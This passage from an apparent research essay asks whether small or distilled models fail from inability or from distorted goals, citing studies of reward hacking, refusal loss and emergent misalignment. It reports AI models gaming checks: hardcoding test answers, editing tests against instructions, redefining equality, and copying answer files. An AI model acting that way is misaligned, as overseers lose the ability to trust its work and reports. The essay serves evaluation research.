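Stopping a car takes no driving skill, so the small networks could presumably have done it. They probably lacked the ability to discover that stopping increased their reward. The pandemic simulation, however, required skill. Larger networks tightened restrictions early, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. These networks did well on everything the reward measured. The harm came from the political cost of imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them, which the reward did not include.

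These results are hard to apply to a distilled language model because the networks were tiny. In the version of the highway task that rewarded speed, the researchers' example of a trustworthy network had one hidden layer of four units.

### Two language models with the same weakness

Size made much less difference in the language models tested in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train another model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as correct by definition. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies.

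One way to optimize against a proxy is to write n answers and keep the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the resulting behaviour and the model's original behaviour, the true score roughly follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α is how fast the true score improves at first and β is how quickly the proxy's flaws eat into that improvement. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. For this method the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the best choice would be to pick from about 1,400 answers, which gives a true score of 1.25. Picking from 60,000 would lower it to 1.16, although the proxy would rate the chosen answer more highly.

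Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The true score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy score and true score was also similar, although the researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster. The larger model gave better answers overall but gained less from optimization. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The results were probably similar because both models could already write the kinds of answers the proxy overrated. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 is itself a search for the proxy's weaknesses, so the model needs no information about where they are.

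How far developers can usefully optimize a proxy also depends on how much data it was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the best achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 40%. If developers increase K without collecting more comparisons, they eventually gain nothing more and risk exploiting the proxy's errors. The experiments used a single 4-billion-parameter model to write the answers, so they can't show whether a smaller one would run into those errors sooner.

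There is also some evidence that small models rely more on the simplest flaws in a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a model directly on preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. Smaller models exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger ones did, and so did models that were kept close to their starting behaviour. This kind of exploitation requires almost no ability, because any model that can write an answer can write a longer one.

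### Learning to cheat on tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) describe the experiment closest to the student programmer's situation. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems, rewarding them for the share of visible tests they passed. The visible tests were incomplete, and the software that ran them had three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, measured whether the programs worked. Beigi and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the visible tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

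They also showed each model the same set of hacks and asked about them. The last column below gives the share of hacks for which the model clearly assessed whether the program was correct, predicted whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and explained how it could pass the tests without solving the problem.

| Parameters | Hack rate after training | Hacks the model could explain |
|---|---|---|
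| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

All three models belong to the Qwen2.5-Coder family. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from two other families, OLMo and Llama 3, had hack rates of about 45% to 50%, so the result isn't specific to Qwen. Beigi and colleagues describe a threshold somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Three model sizes are weak evidence for that conclusion. Beigi and colleagues list a 32-billion-parameter model among those they trained, but they give no hack rate for it in their discussion of size. The difference between the 7- and 14-billion models may also reflect instruction training as well as size. The 7-billion model's score matches the one they report for a version without instruction training, whereas the 14-billion model had been trained to follow instructions. Instruction training made models better at explaining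 hacks in all three families.

The 8% hack rate doesn't mean the smallest model usually did honest work, either. A program that fails both sets of tests counts as an ordinary failure, so a model that failed every test on every problem would have a hack rate of zero.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the abilities needed for hacking appeared one after another. At about step 27 of training, the model began to judge whether programs were correct, and at about step 47 it began to predict what the tests would accept. It could explain specific exploits from about step 103, but sustained hacking didn't begin until about step 164. Its pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the visible tests rose to 86%. In between, more of its programs passed the visible tests but only some of the complete ones, so partial solutions became common before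 outright hacks did.

The model's explanations of its hacks also changed. At step 40, 82% of them treated the hack as a correct solution, and 11% acknowledged that it wasn't. By step 200, those shares were 14% and 74%. An early hack could be an honest mistake about what counts as solving the problem. That is much harder to say when the model writes that its program doesn't solve the problem and submits it because the tests will pass, even though both programs would get the same test results.

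A model's statements may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so Beigi and colleagues also removed the patterns of activity inside the network associated with the three abilities. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming, with no mention of an evaluator, fell only from 61% to 59%. The abilities seem to contribute to hacking, though the intervention also made partial solutions rarer and ordinary failures more common.

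Once the model had learned to hack, it adapted quickly. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes and continued training from about step 180, hacking moved to whichever loophole was left. In another run, they rewarded the model for passing the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could still explain hacks about as well as before, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps when they brought back the faulty reward. So a model that rarely hacks may still be able to. But the move between loopholes took dozens of training steps, so it doesn't show that a model would look for another loophole by itself after training, as a system pursuing the proxy might.

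### Passing the tests without a working program

Weaker models looked worse in another set of programming experiments. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large jobs, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a specification and visible tests, which it could run as often as it liked. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. The agents had no special training on these jobs, so any exploitation came from how they used the tests during the work.

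Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. Models with lower scores on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, did much worse on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. It was larger for weaker models, but even the strongest had one.

They argue that any gap reflects gaming, because a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But an agent that tried to meet the specification and failed would have a gap too. Suppose each visible test needs one feature to work and each hidden test needs five. An honest agent that gets each feature right 98% of the time would pass 98% of visible tests and 0.98⁵, or 90%, of hidden ones. At 95% per feature, it would pass 95% of visible tests but only 77% of hidden ones. The weaker agent's gap is 18 points and the stronger agent's is 8, although neither has gamed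 anything. Both could also use the visible tests to find and fix mistakes, which would bring their visible scores closer together and widen both gaps.

When Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. The most common problem was that agents had written each feature separately without connecting them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't find columns added by the code for joining tables. Zhao and colleagues say this agent wasn't deliberately hacking. Weaker models wrote more programs of this kind and fewer that really worked.

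The most elaborate cheat came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Asked to write a compiler, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex needed considerable skill to build the table, but a rule in the software managing the run, not the model, selected it over the genuine compiler because of its higher visible score.

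Zhao and colleagues also showed agents tests that combined features. On one database job, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could evidently do most of that work when the tests required it. On the compiler job the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, which looks more like inability. Researchers can separate inability from exploitation of the proxy more carefully with matched tasks that differ only in whether a shortcut is available.

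Strong models also leave out what their tests don't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, using more than 900 test programs. Zhao and colleagues ran a separate set of tests on the compiler, which passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the extra failures on the hidden tests came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that gave a function too many inputs. A model that can write a working compiler could almost certainly write that check, but the tests used during development contained only valid programs, so leaving it out never caused a failure.

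### The same size with different training

Differences in size or general ability can't explain why some equally capable models exploit tests far more than others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models with access to tools multi-step jobs, such as analysing logs and training small prediction models, in an environment that contained shortcuts. One job was to extract matching records from a large log, which took about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file that already held the answers and copied them in two steps. Thaman counted such runs as exploits even when the final answer was correct.

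| Model | Jobs done correctly | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models have the same design, initial training and number of parameters (671 billion). V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited shortcuts about 23 times as often overall, and more often in all four kinds of job. Thaman calls the comparison observational, because the models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. Still, neither size nor a lack of ability can explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of jobs, but o3 used exploits in nearly one run in eight and Claude Opus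 4.5 in none.

The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, typically 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, though some increases, including Claude Opus 4.5's, were not statistically significant. Rates also jumped when models had to complete five steps in a row. The fifth step was the first they couldn't check themselves, because the grader used data they didn't have.

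If small models respond to difficulty the same way, a capacity-limited student should take a shortcut more often than its teacher, because jobs that are easy for the teacher are hard for the student. This is a guess, since Thaman made the jobs harder rather than the models smaller. But a small student may be too weak to recognize the shortcut.

Developers can also make cheating harder. Thaman protected the grading files, restricted what models could read and checked intermediate steps more strictly. Across all the models, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of jobs done correctly stayed at about 83%.

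### Shallow programs and deliberate exploits

Findings on weak models seem to conflict partly because researchers count hacks differently. The database program that passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones adds 65 points to the gap that Zhao and colleagues measure. Beigi and colleagues would call the same program "narrow-honest" rather than a hack, because it meets part of the specification. A weak model that writes many such programs would therefore appear to hack often in the first study but not in the second.

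The rest of the conflict seems to come from how much skill each way of passing the tests requires. In the refund job, the student could write a shallow program that handles only what the visible tests check, exploit a loophole in the test software, or write a complete program. Suppose its chances of passing the visible tests with each approach are as follows.

| Student | Shallow program | Loophole | Complete program |
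|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| Middling | 85% | 95% | 60% |
| Strong | 95% | 99% | 98% |

If training rewards only passing the visible tests, the weak student will mostly write shallow programs and the middling student will learn to use the loophole. This prediction fits the low hack rate of the smallest Qwen model, the high rates of the larger ones, and the disconnected features in the weaker models' programs. The strong student passes nearly as often with honest work as with the loophole, so small differences in training could determine which one it learns to use. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero may be an example.

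Deliberate exploitation therefore seems to require a minimum level of skill, at least when a model has to find the loophole itself. That minimum varies with the loophole, and nobody has measured it across enough model sizes to say where it usually lies. Shallow solutions have no such minimum, so a company should mostly expect those from a very small student. Shallow solutions, such as a billing program that leaves out refunds, are also the hardest failures to interpret.

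Almost all of this evidence comes from models that learned from a reward or kept revising their work against tests. A distilled student doesn't have to discover a cheat that is already in its teacher's answers, and copying a short piece of code that fools the tests may take far less ability than inventing it. Beigi and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely learned to hack from the reward alone, but they didn't test whether it could learn the 14-billion-parameter model's hacks by training on its programs.

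## Which of the teacher's dispositions reach the student

A student that learns from its teacher's answers may pick up the teacher's habits along with its skills. According to the argument for harmless incompetence, smaller students should lose skills before they lose their goal, because a student uses its goal on every task and each skill on only a few. If so, a smaller student should make arithmetic mistakes well before it starts to behave badly.

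Researchers who test which dispositions reach the student rarely measure its aim. Most count how often it refuses harmful requests, because refusals are easy to score. A refusal habit is a learned response to a recognizable kind of request, as when the student programmer declines to write code that secretly overcharges elderly customers. A trait is broader and shows up across unrelated tasks, such as a tendency to play down its mistakes in billing code, in emails and in reviews of other people's work. An aim is something a system adjusts its behaviour to achieve, so if someone blocks one route, it tries another. The student programmer could lose its refusal habit and still try to meet every honest specification, or refuse every shady request while aiming only to pass the visible tests.

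### Students that stopped refusing

Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled teachers with 7 to 9 billion parameters into students with 2 to 3 billion, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The students became better at following instructions, but they also complied with more of the harmful requests in two standard tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

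| Student | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | SORRY-Bench, before | SORRY-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7% | 30.8% | 36.3% | 41.0% |

These small students had the capacity to refuse harmful requests. Their developers had trained them to, and they refused most such requests before the experiment began. They forgot this behavior while training on data that never required it, so the loss doesn't show that small students lack the capacity for their teachers' good conduct.

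One comparison counts against the idea that the students had room for refusals or for the new skills, but not for both. Budathoki and colleagues also trained the Llama student on the same instructions without a teacher. This version followed instructions equally well, but complied with 22.5% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 39.8% for the version trained with a teacher. The format of the training data mattered too. The table shows students trained in the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the model's reply. When the instructions were plain text, the Qwen student's HarmBench figure hardly changed and the Gemma student's SORRY-Bench figure rose only to 19.2%, although the Llama student still complied with 29.8% of the HarmBench requests. Each student was the same size in all of these runs, so capacity can't explain the differences.

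Putting refusals in the training data, the obvious remedy, can fail to make students safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of their test requests in ten languages. They trained three students on its responses to about 28,000 other risky requests. All three then gave unsafe answers more often than before, though the Llama student's increase was small enough to be due to chance.

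| Student | Before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

A student's model family seems to have mattered at least as much as its size. The smallest student got much worse than the others, which looks like an effect of capacity. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with students of 12 to 14 billion parameters, those got worse too, by 8.4 points for a Llama model, 6.8 for a Gemma model and 0.9 for a Qwen model.

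The training data explains more. Another AI model judged about a third of o1-mini's responses to be borderline, meaning they discussed a sensitive subject carefully without refusing outright. The students seem to have picked up the willingness to discuss such subjects but not the care. When Zhang and colleagues removed the borderline responses, the Llama and Qwen students ended up safer than they started. The Gemma student didn't, so limited capacity may have played some part there.

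The students' conduct also changed separately from their skill. All three lost between 5 and 8 points on school mathematics problems, and training on simple refusals alone barely changed that loss, even though it made two of them safer. In Swahili, the Qwen student had given unintelligible or irrelevant answers to 87% of requests before training. Training made about a tenth of its answers more fluent, and its unsafe answers increased by a similar amount. Its incompetence had been hiding some of its bad conduct, as Armstrong warned can happen in weak systems.

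Both studies are about refusal habits. They give reason to doubt that a model automatically keeps its good conduct when it loses skill, but they aren't evidence of a distorted goal. A model that follows instructions indiscriminately will comply with harmful ones without wanting any harm.

### Traits that travel in unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked, the student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before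 training.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' common starting point. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and someone changes the teacher's slightly to make it love cats. That change also slightly alters the numbers the teacher writes. The student can match those numbers by changing its own parameters in much the same way, which makes it love cats too. If the student started with different parameters, the change that matches the numbers may have nothing to do with cats.

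On this account, subliminal learning should hardly affect ordinary distillation, because a smaller student can't have the same parameters as its teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that a common starting point isn't necessary but makes a large difference when the student learns from numbers. They compared students of teachers biased towards an animal with control students, whose teachers had no bias. In the Pythia family of small open models, when teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and their median gain in the probability of naming it was 35 points. When one model had 160 million parameters and the other 410 million, only 18% of the students did, and the median gain among them was 1.9 points.

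A common starting point no longer gave an advantage in on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tried. The training text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's next-word probabilities still favoured them. In related tests, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer, so the channel was more closely related to the trait than it first appears.

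Tang and colleagues also found that the 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. If small students generally learn so little from larger teachers, their size partly protects them from their teachers' quirks. A result from one small model isn't enough to show this general pattern, especially since a model's ability to acquire a preference also depended on how far its original training had progressed.

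It is unclear how stable these acquired preferences are. Nief and colleagues found that the preferences disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did get a transfer when training all parameters, so the effect isn't only a product of the adapter. But Nief and colleagues also trained a Qwen student with its default system prompt, which tells the model its name and maker. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals with that prompt and in 13% without it, which is closer to a habit triggered by a cue than to a stable trait. The transfer can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student at first picks up related traits along with the teacher's trait, and that the transfer becomes more specific as training continues.

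A taste for wolves is harmless, but weakened refusals can spread in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter models by altering their internal activity. They had the altered models answer up to 1,000 harmless questions and trained fresh copies of the original models on the answers. Control students learned from the unaltered models' answers to the same questions. The transfer ratio is the share of the teacher's deterioration that reaches the student:

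transfer ratio = (student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (altered teacher's compliance − original teacher's compliance)

At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 92%, or 88 points. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for the control student. This 54-point difference is 0.61 times the teacher's increase.

| Strength of suppression | Llama 2 teacher | Qwen 2.5 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen 2.5 student | Llama 2 ratio | Qwen 2.5 ratio |
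|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, while the Qwen student became steadily less safe. This is better evidence of inheritance than the two distillation studies because it includes control students. They also trained on harmless answers, so they should have forgotten roughly as much, yet their compliance rose by only one or two points. However, König and colleagues tested only 100 harmful requests and didn't check whether a random change to the teacher would have had the same effect. Teacher and student were also the same size, so the ratios can't show what a smaller student would inherit.

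These experiments suggest that a student's bad conduct could come from its teacher rather than from its own limited capacity. In principle, a good teacher's dispositions could pass to its student in the same way, which would help the case for harmless incompetence. But an odd preference or a weaker tendency to refuse isn't an aim, and the experiments don't show that aims pass from teacher to student this way.

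### Shrinking a single model

Compressing a model gives cleaner evidence about capacity because the original and the smaller version share a training history. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, removing between an eighth and a quarter of each model's layers. They tested the models before any retraining, so forgetting from retraining did not affect the results.

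The pruned models kept at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and at most 5% in calling software tools. They refused between 29% and 51% of unsafe requests, down from between 66% and 97% before pruning. Pruning therefore reduced skills more than refusals, which is roughly what the case for harmless incompetence predicts.

But refusing is also easier than solving a mathematics problem. Dhoka and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of 27 phrases appeared near its beginning, but counted a mathematics answer as correct only if it ended with exactly the right number. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, a refusal takes one, and pruning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 85%. The model's success on the problem falls from 82% to 4%, while its refusals fall only from 99% to 85%. Refusals would therefore survive pruning better than mathematics even if pruning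 damaged every step equally and nothing specially protected good conduct.

Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models on answers from the unpruned originals, a kind of distillation. After a million tokens spread evenly over six kinds of data, the models had regained at least 96% of their original safety scores but only 15% to 38% of their mathematics scores. The safety scores count both refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones. Refusing therefore seems to take little capacity, as Christiano would expect, but it still depended on the retraining data. When the refusal examples were left out, the Qwen model refused 50% of unsafe requests, compared with 97% before pruning.

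Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less numerical precision, can worsen a model's behavior without an obvious loss of quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten versions, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while the quality of the text stayed about the same or improved. Under two common four-bit methods, refusals fell by 62 and 68 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and by 23 and 21 points in the 3-billion-parameter one. This suggests that smaller models are more fragile, but it compares only two sizes. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) similarly reports that, after pruning, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model was less reliably safe than larger ones.

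Kadadekar's results seem to reverse the order that Dhoka and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different skills. Kadadekar judged quality by how coherent answers were and how closely they resembled reference texts, and a model can do well on both while getting arithmetic wrong. The amount of compression matters as well. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in versions stored at about five bits or more, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization sometimes makes a model refuse more.

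A model that refuses fewer harmful requests can still distinguish them from harmless ones. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the two. In the quantized models that Kadadekar examined, this direction had a similarity above 0.97 to the direction in the originals, where 1 means identical. Budathoki and colleagues made the same measurement on their distilled students and got between 0.53 and 0.75 after training in the chat format. So distillation had changed how the students represented harmful requests. The quantized models probably still recognized such requests but refused them less often.

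Some of the damage from compression is close to random. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, yet average bias scores moved by less than 2%. Answers the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to switch. This fits the view that most failures follow no goal, since a new goal should push the answers mostly in one direction. But the changes weren't entirely random, since the averages hid differences of up to 18.6% between demographic groups.

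### From bad answers to a bad character

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests hasn't necessarily acquired a tendency to do harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes removing the parameters most involved in producing harmful answers. In some models, this reduced harmful answers even after researchers had disabled refusal, which suggests that refusing and producing harmful answers depend partly on different mechanisms. In other models, removing the parameters no longer reduced harmful answers once refusal was disabled.

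Honesty is closer to a trait, and it doesn't appear to increase with skill. The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) scores honesty separately from accuracy by finding out what a model believes and then checking whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This is some reason to think a smaller student needn't be less honest than its teacher, although models in such comparisons differ in training as well as size.

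Training models on bad answers provides the clearest case of a broad bad trait. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When they asked the retrained model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment". The OpenAI team traced much of it to one pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

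Emergent misalignment also occurs in models much smaller than GPT-4o. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in a model with 500 million parameters. Researchers need to check that answers from such small models are coherent, because a confused model can say alarming things by accident. The OpenAI team discarded incoherent answers and drew new ones. When they trained models by reinforcement learning, they used the latest version that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time. Confusion alone therefore doesn't explain the malicious answers that remained.

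Emergent misalignment makes incompetence harder to distinguish from bad character, because models became misaligned after training on answers that were merely wrong. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. In a scheme where each copy helps to train the next, one copy's honest mistakes could in principle give its successor a bad trait. But the examples in the experiment were wrong on purpose, and an honest copy's mistakes would be mixed with good work. With mixed data, the effect depended on the proportion of wrong answers. The effect was also easy to undo. About 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

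A teacher that cheats may pass on other dispositions along with the cheating. Models that had learned reward hacking on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. So if a student programmer copies a few programs containing tables of test answers, the company should also check whether the student has become less honest about its other work.

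## How to tell inability from a distorted goal

There are three possible explanations for why the student's billing program leaves out refunds. The student may be unable to write refund code. It may have been trying only to pass the visible tests. Or it may have lost track of the task, in which case it would probably fail differently next time. The program fits all three explanations, so the company has to test the student under different conditions. Six tests are worth running, roughly in the order below, though each can mislead.

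### Can the student do the task at all?

The company should first give the student a version of the job with no shortcut, where only working refund code will pass. If the student still can't write it, the lack of refund code in its other programs isn't evidence about its goal. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the same check.

Failure on a large job is hard to interpret, because the student may lack one of the necessary skills or may have them all and not use them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by testing the parts of a job on their own. They asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure each one as often as it liked, with a typical error of about 10% each time.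 In a separate exercise, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. From its errors there, the researchers simulated the tower it would build if it measured just as carefully and then picked the two blocks it believed were tallest. Their score for goal-directedness is

(actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

A model scores 0.5 if its towers average 16 cm when random choices would average 15 cm and its measuring skill should give 17 cm. A model that measures poorly can still score 1, because the formula compares its towers with what its own skill allows.

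Most of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier, didn't fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

The same method would work for the student programmer. If it gets refunds right in 90% of separate exercises and repeated orders right in 90%, it should get both right in about 81% of complete programs, provided the errors are independent. If it gets both right in only 40%, it either isn't using skills it has or can't combine them. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model understands how the parts fit together, and their logs mostly support this for towers. That assumption would be riskier for programs, because the coding agents that Zhao and colleagues tested often wrote features that worked separately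 but not together.

A model's failure to use an ability it has also doesn't show what it was aiming for instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would discourage careful measurement. Brevity and speed are rival goals of a sort, but very different from cheating on tests.

### The same task with the shortcut open and closed

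Matched tasks give more direct evidence. The company prepares two versions of each task that differ only in whether a shortcut exists, and compares the results.

In an invented example, two students, P and Q, attempt two versions of 100 programming tasks. In one version, the visible tests cover the whole specification. In the other, they leave out a requirement, so a program can pass without meeting it. P and Q each solve 60 tasks when the tests are complete. When the tests are incomplete, P solves 59. Q solves 25, passes the visible tests on another 70 without meeting the full specification, and fails the visible tests on the other 5.

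P has barely changed. To interpret Q's results, the company needs to know which tasks fall into each group. Suppose the 25 tasks that Q still solves are all among its original 60, and the 5 outright failures are not.

| Q's result with complete tests | Solved with the gap | Passed visible tests only | Failed visible tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 25 | 35 | 0 | 60 |
| Not solved | 0 | 35 | 5 | 40 |

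Q used the shortcut on 70 tasks, 35 of which it could have done correctly. Only those 35 are evidence that it preferred the proxy. On the other 35, Q had no correct program, and an honest student might also have handed in an incomplete one whose mistakes happened to fall in the gap. A company that treated all 70 as evidence of a distorted goal would count twice as many cases as it should.

These counts are reliable only if the company runs every task several times. If a student has a 60% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks and takes the complete tests twice, it will solve about 60 tasks each time, but not the same 60. On average, it will solve 24 tasks the first time and fail them the second, so it will seem to have abandoned them when nothing has changed.

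With ten runs of each version, the company can compare success rates. If Q solves a task nine times out of ten with complete tests but only twice out of ten with the gap, luck is a very poor explanation, because a student that still had a 90% chance of success would do that badly less than once in a million times. A drop from five successes to four could easily be luck.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) go further and remove any honest way to pass the tests. They took short, self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, then changed the tests to contradict the specification, for example by demanding the answer 3 where the right answer was 2. They had told the models to give priority to the specification, so they counted any passing program as cheating. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench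 tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones, so testing it only on the short problems would have made it look much less prone to cheating.

A model might mistake a single altered test for a correction to the specification, so Zhong and colleagues also made versions in which two tests contradict each other and no model can pass both honestly. GPT-5 still passed 54% of these tasks on SWE-bench. But honest work can't succeed on any of them, so they resemble the 35 tasks that Q couldn't do. The result shows that a model will take a shortcut when it has no other way to pass, but not that it prefers the shortcut when it could also pass honestly.

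Another weakness of matched tasks is that tests also help honest programmers. A failing refund test reminds the student that refunds exist. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, unaltered tasks. Some of the 35 tasks Q abandoned may therefore be ones where it needed the reminder. The company can reduce this problem by stating the uncovered requirement plainly in both versions, so that the student still has the information without the test.

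### Do the errors have anything in common?

The repeated runs can also separate scattered errors from shared ones, as the bias-variance measure does. If 12 of 20 attempts at the billing job fail and all 12 leave out refunds, the failures probably have a common cause.

That cause may still be inability, so repeated runs are most informative on tasks the student has already shown it can do. If a company has set its student to always give the most likely answer, 20 runs will produce the same program 20 times, and the repetition will prove nothing. The company should instead vary details that ought not to matter, such as the name of the shop or the order of sentences in the specification.

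Errors that serve the same end can also look scattered. Zhong and colleagues found four ways of cheating: editing the tests against explicit instructions, redefining equality so that every comparison came out true, counting how often a function had run so that it could give different answers to the same question, and adding special cases for the inputs in the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. A model that passes half of a set of impossible tasks isn't doing it by accident, even if GPT-5's behavior might seem erratic to someone comparing the code alone. The company should therefore sort failures by what they achieve as well as by how they look.

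### More time, help or a little training

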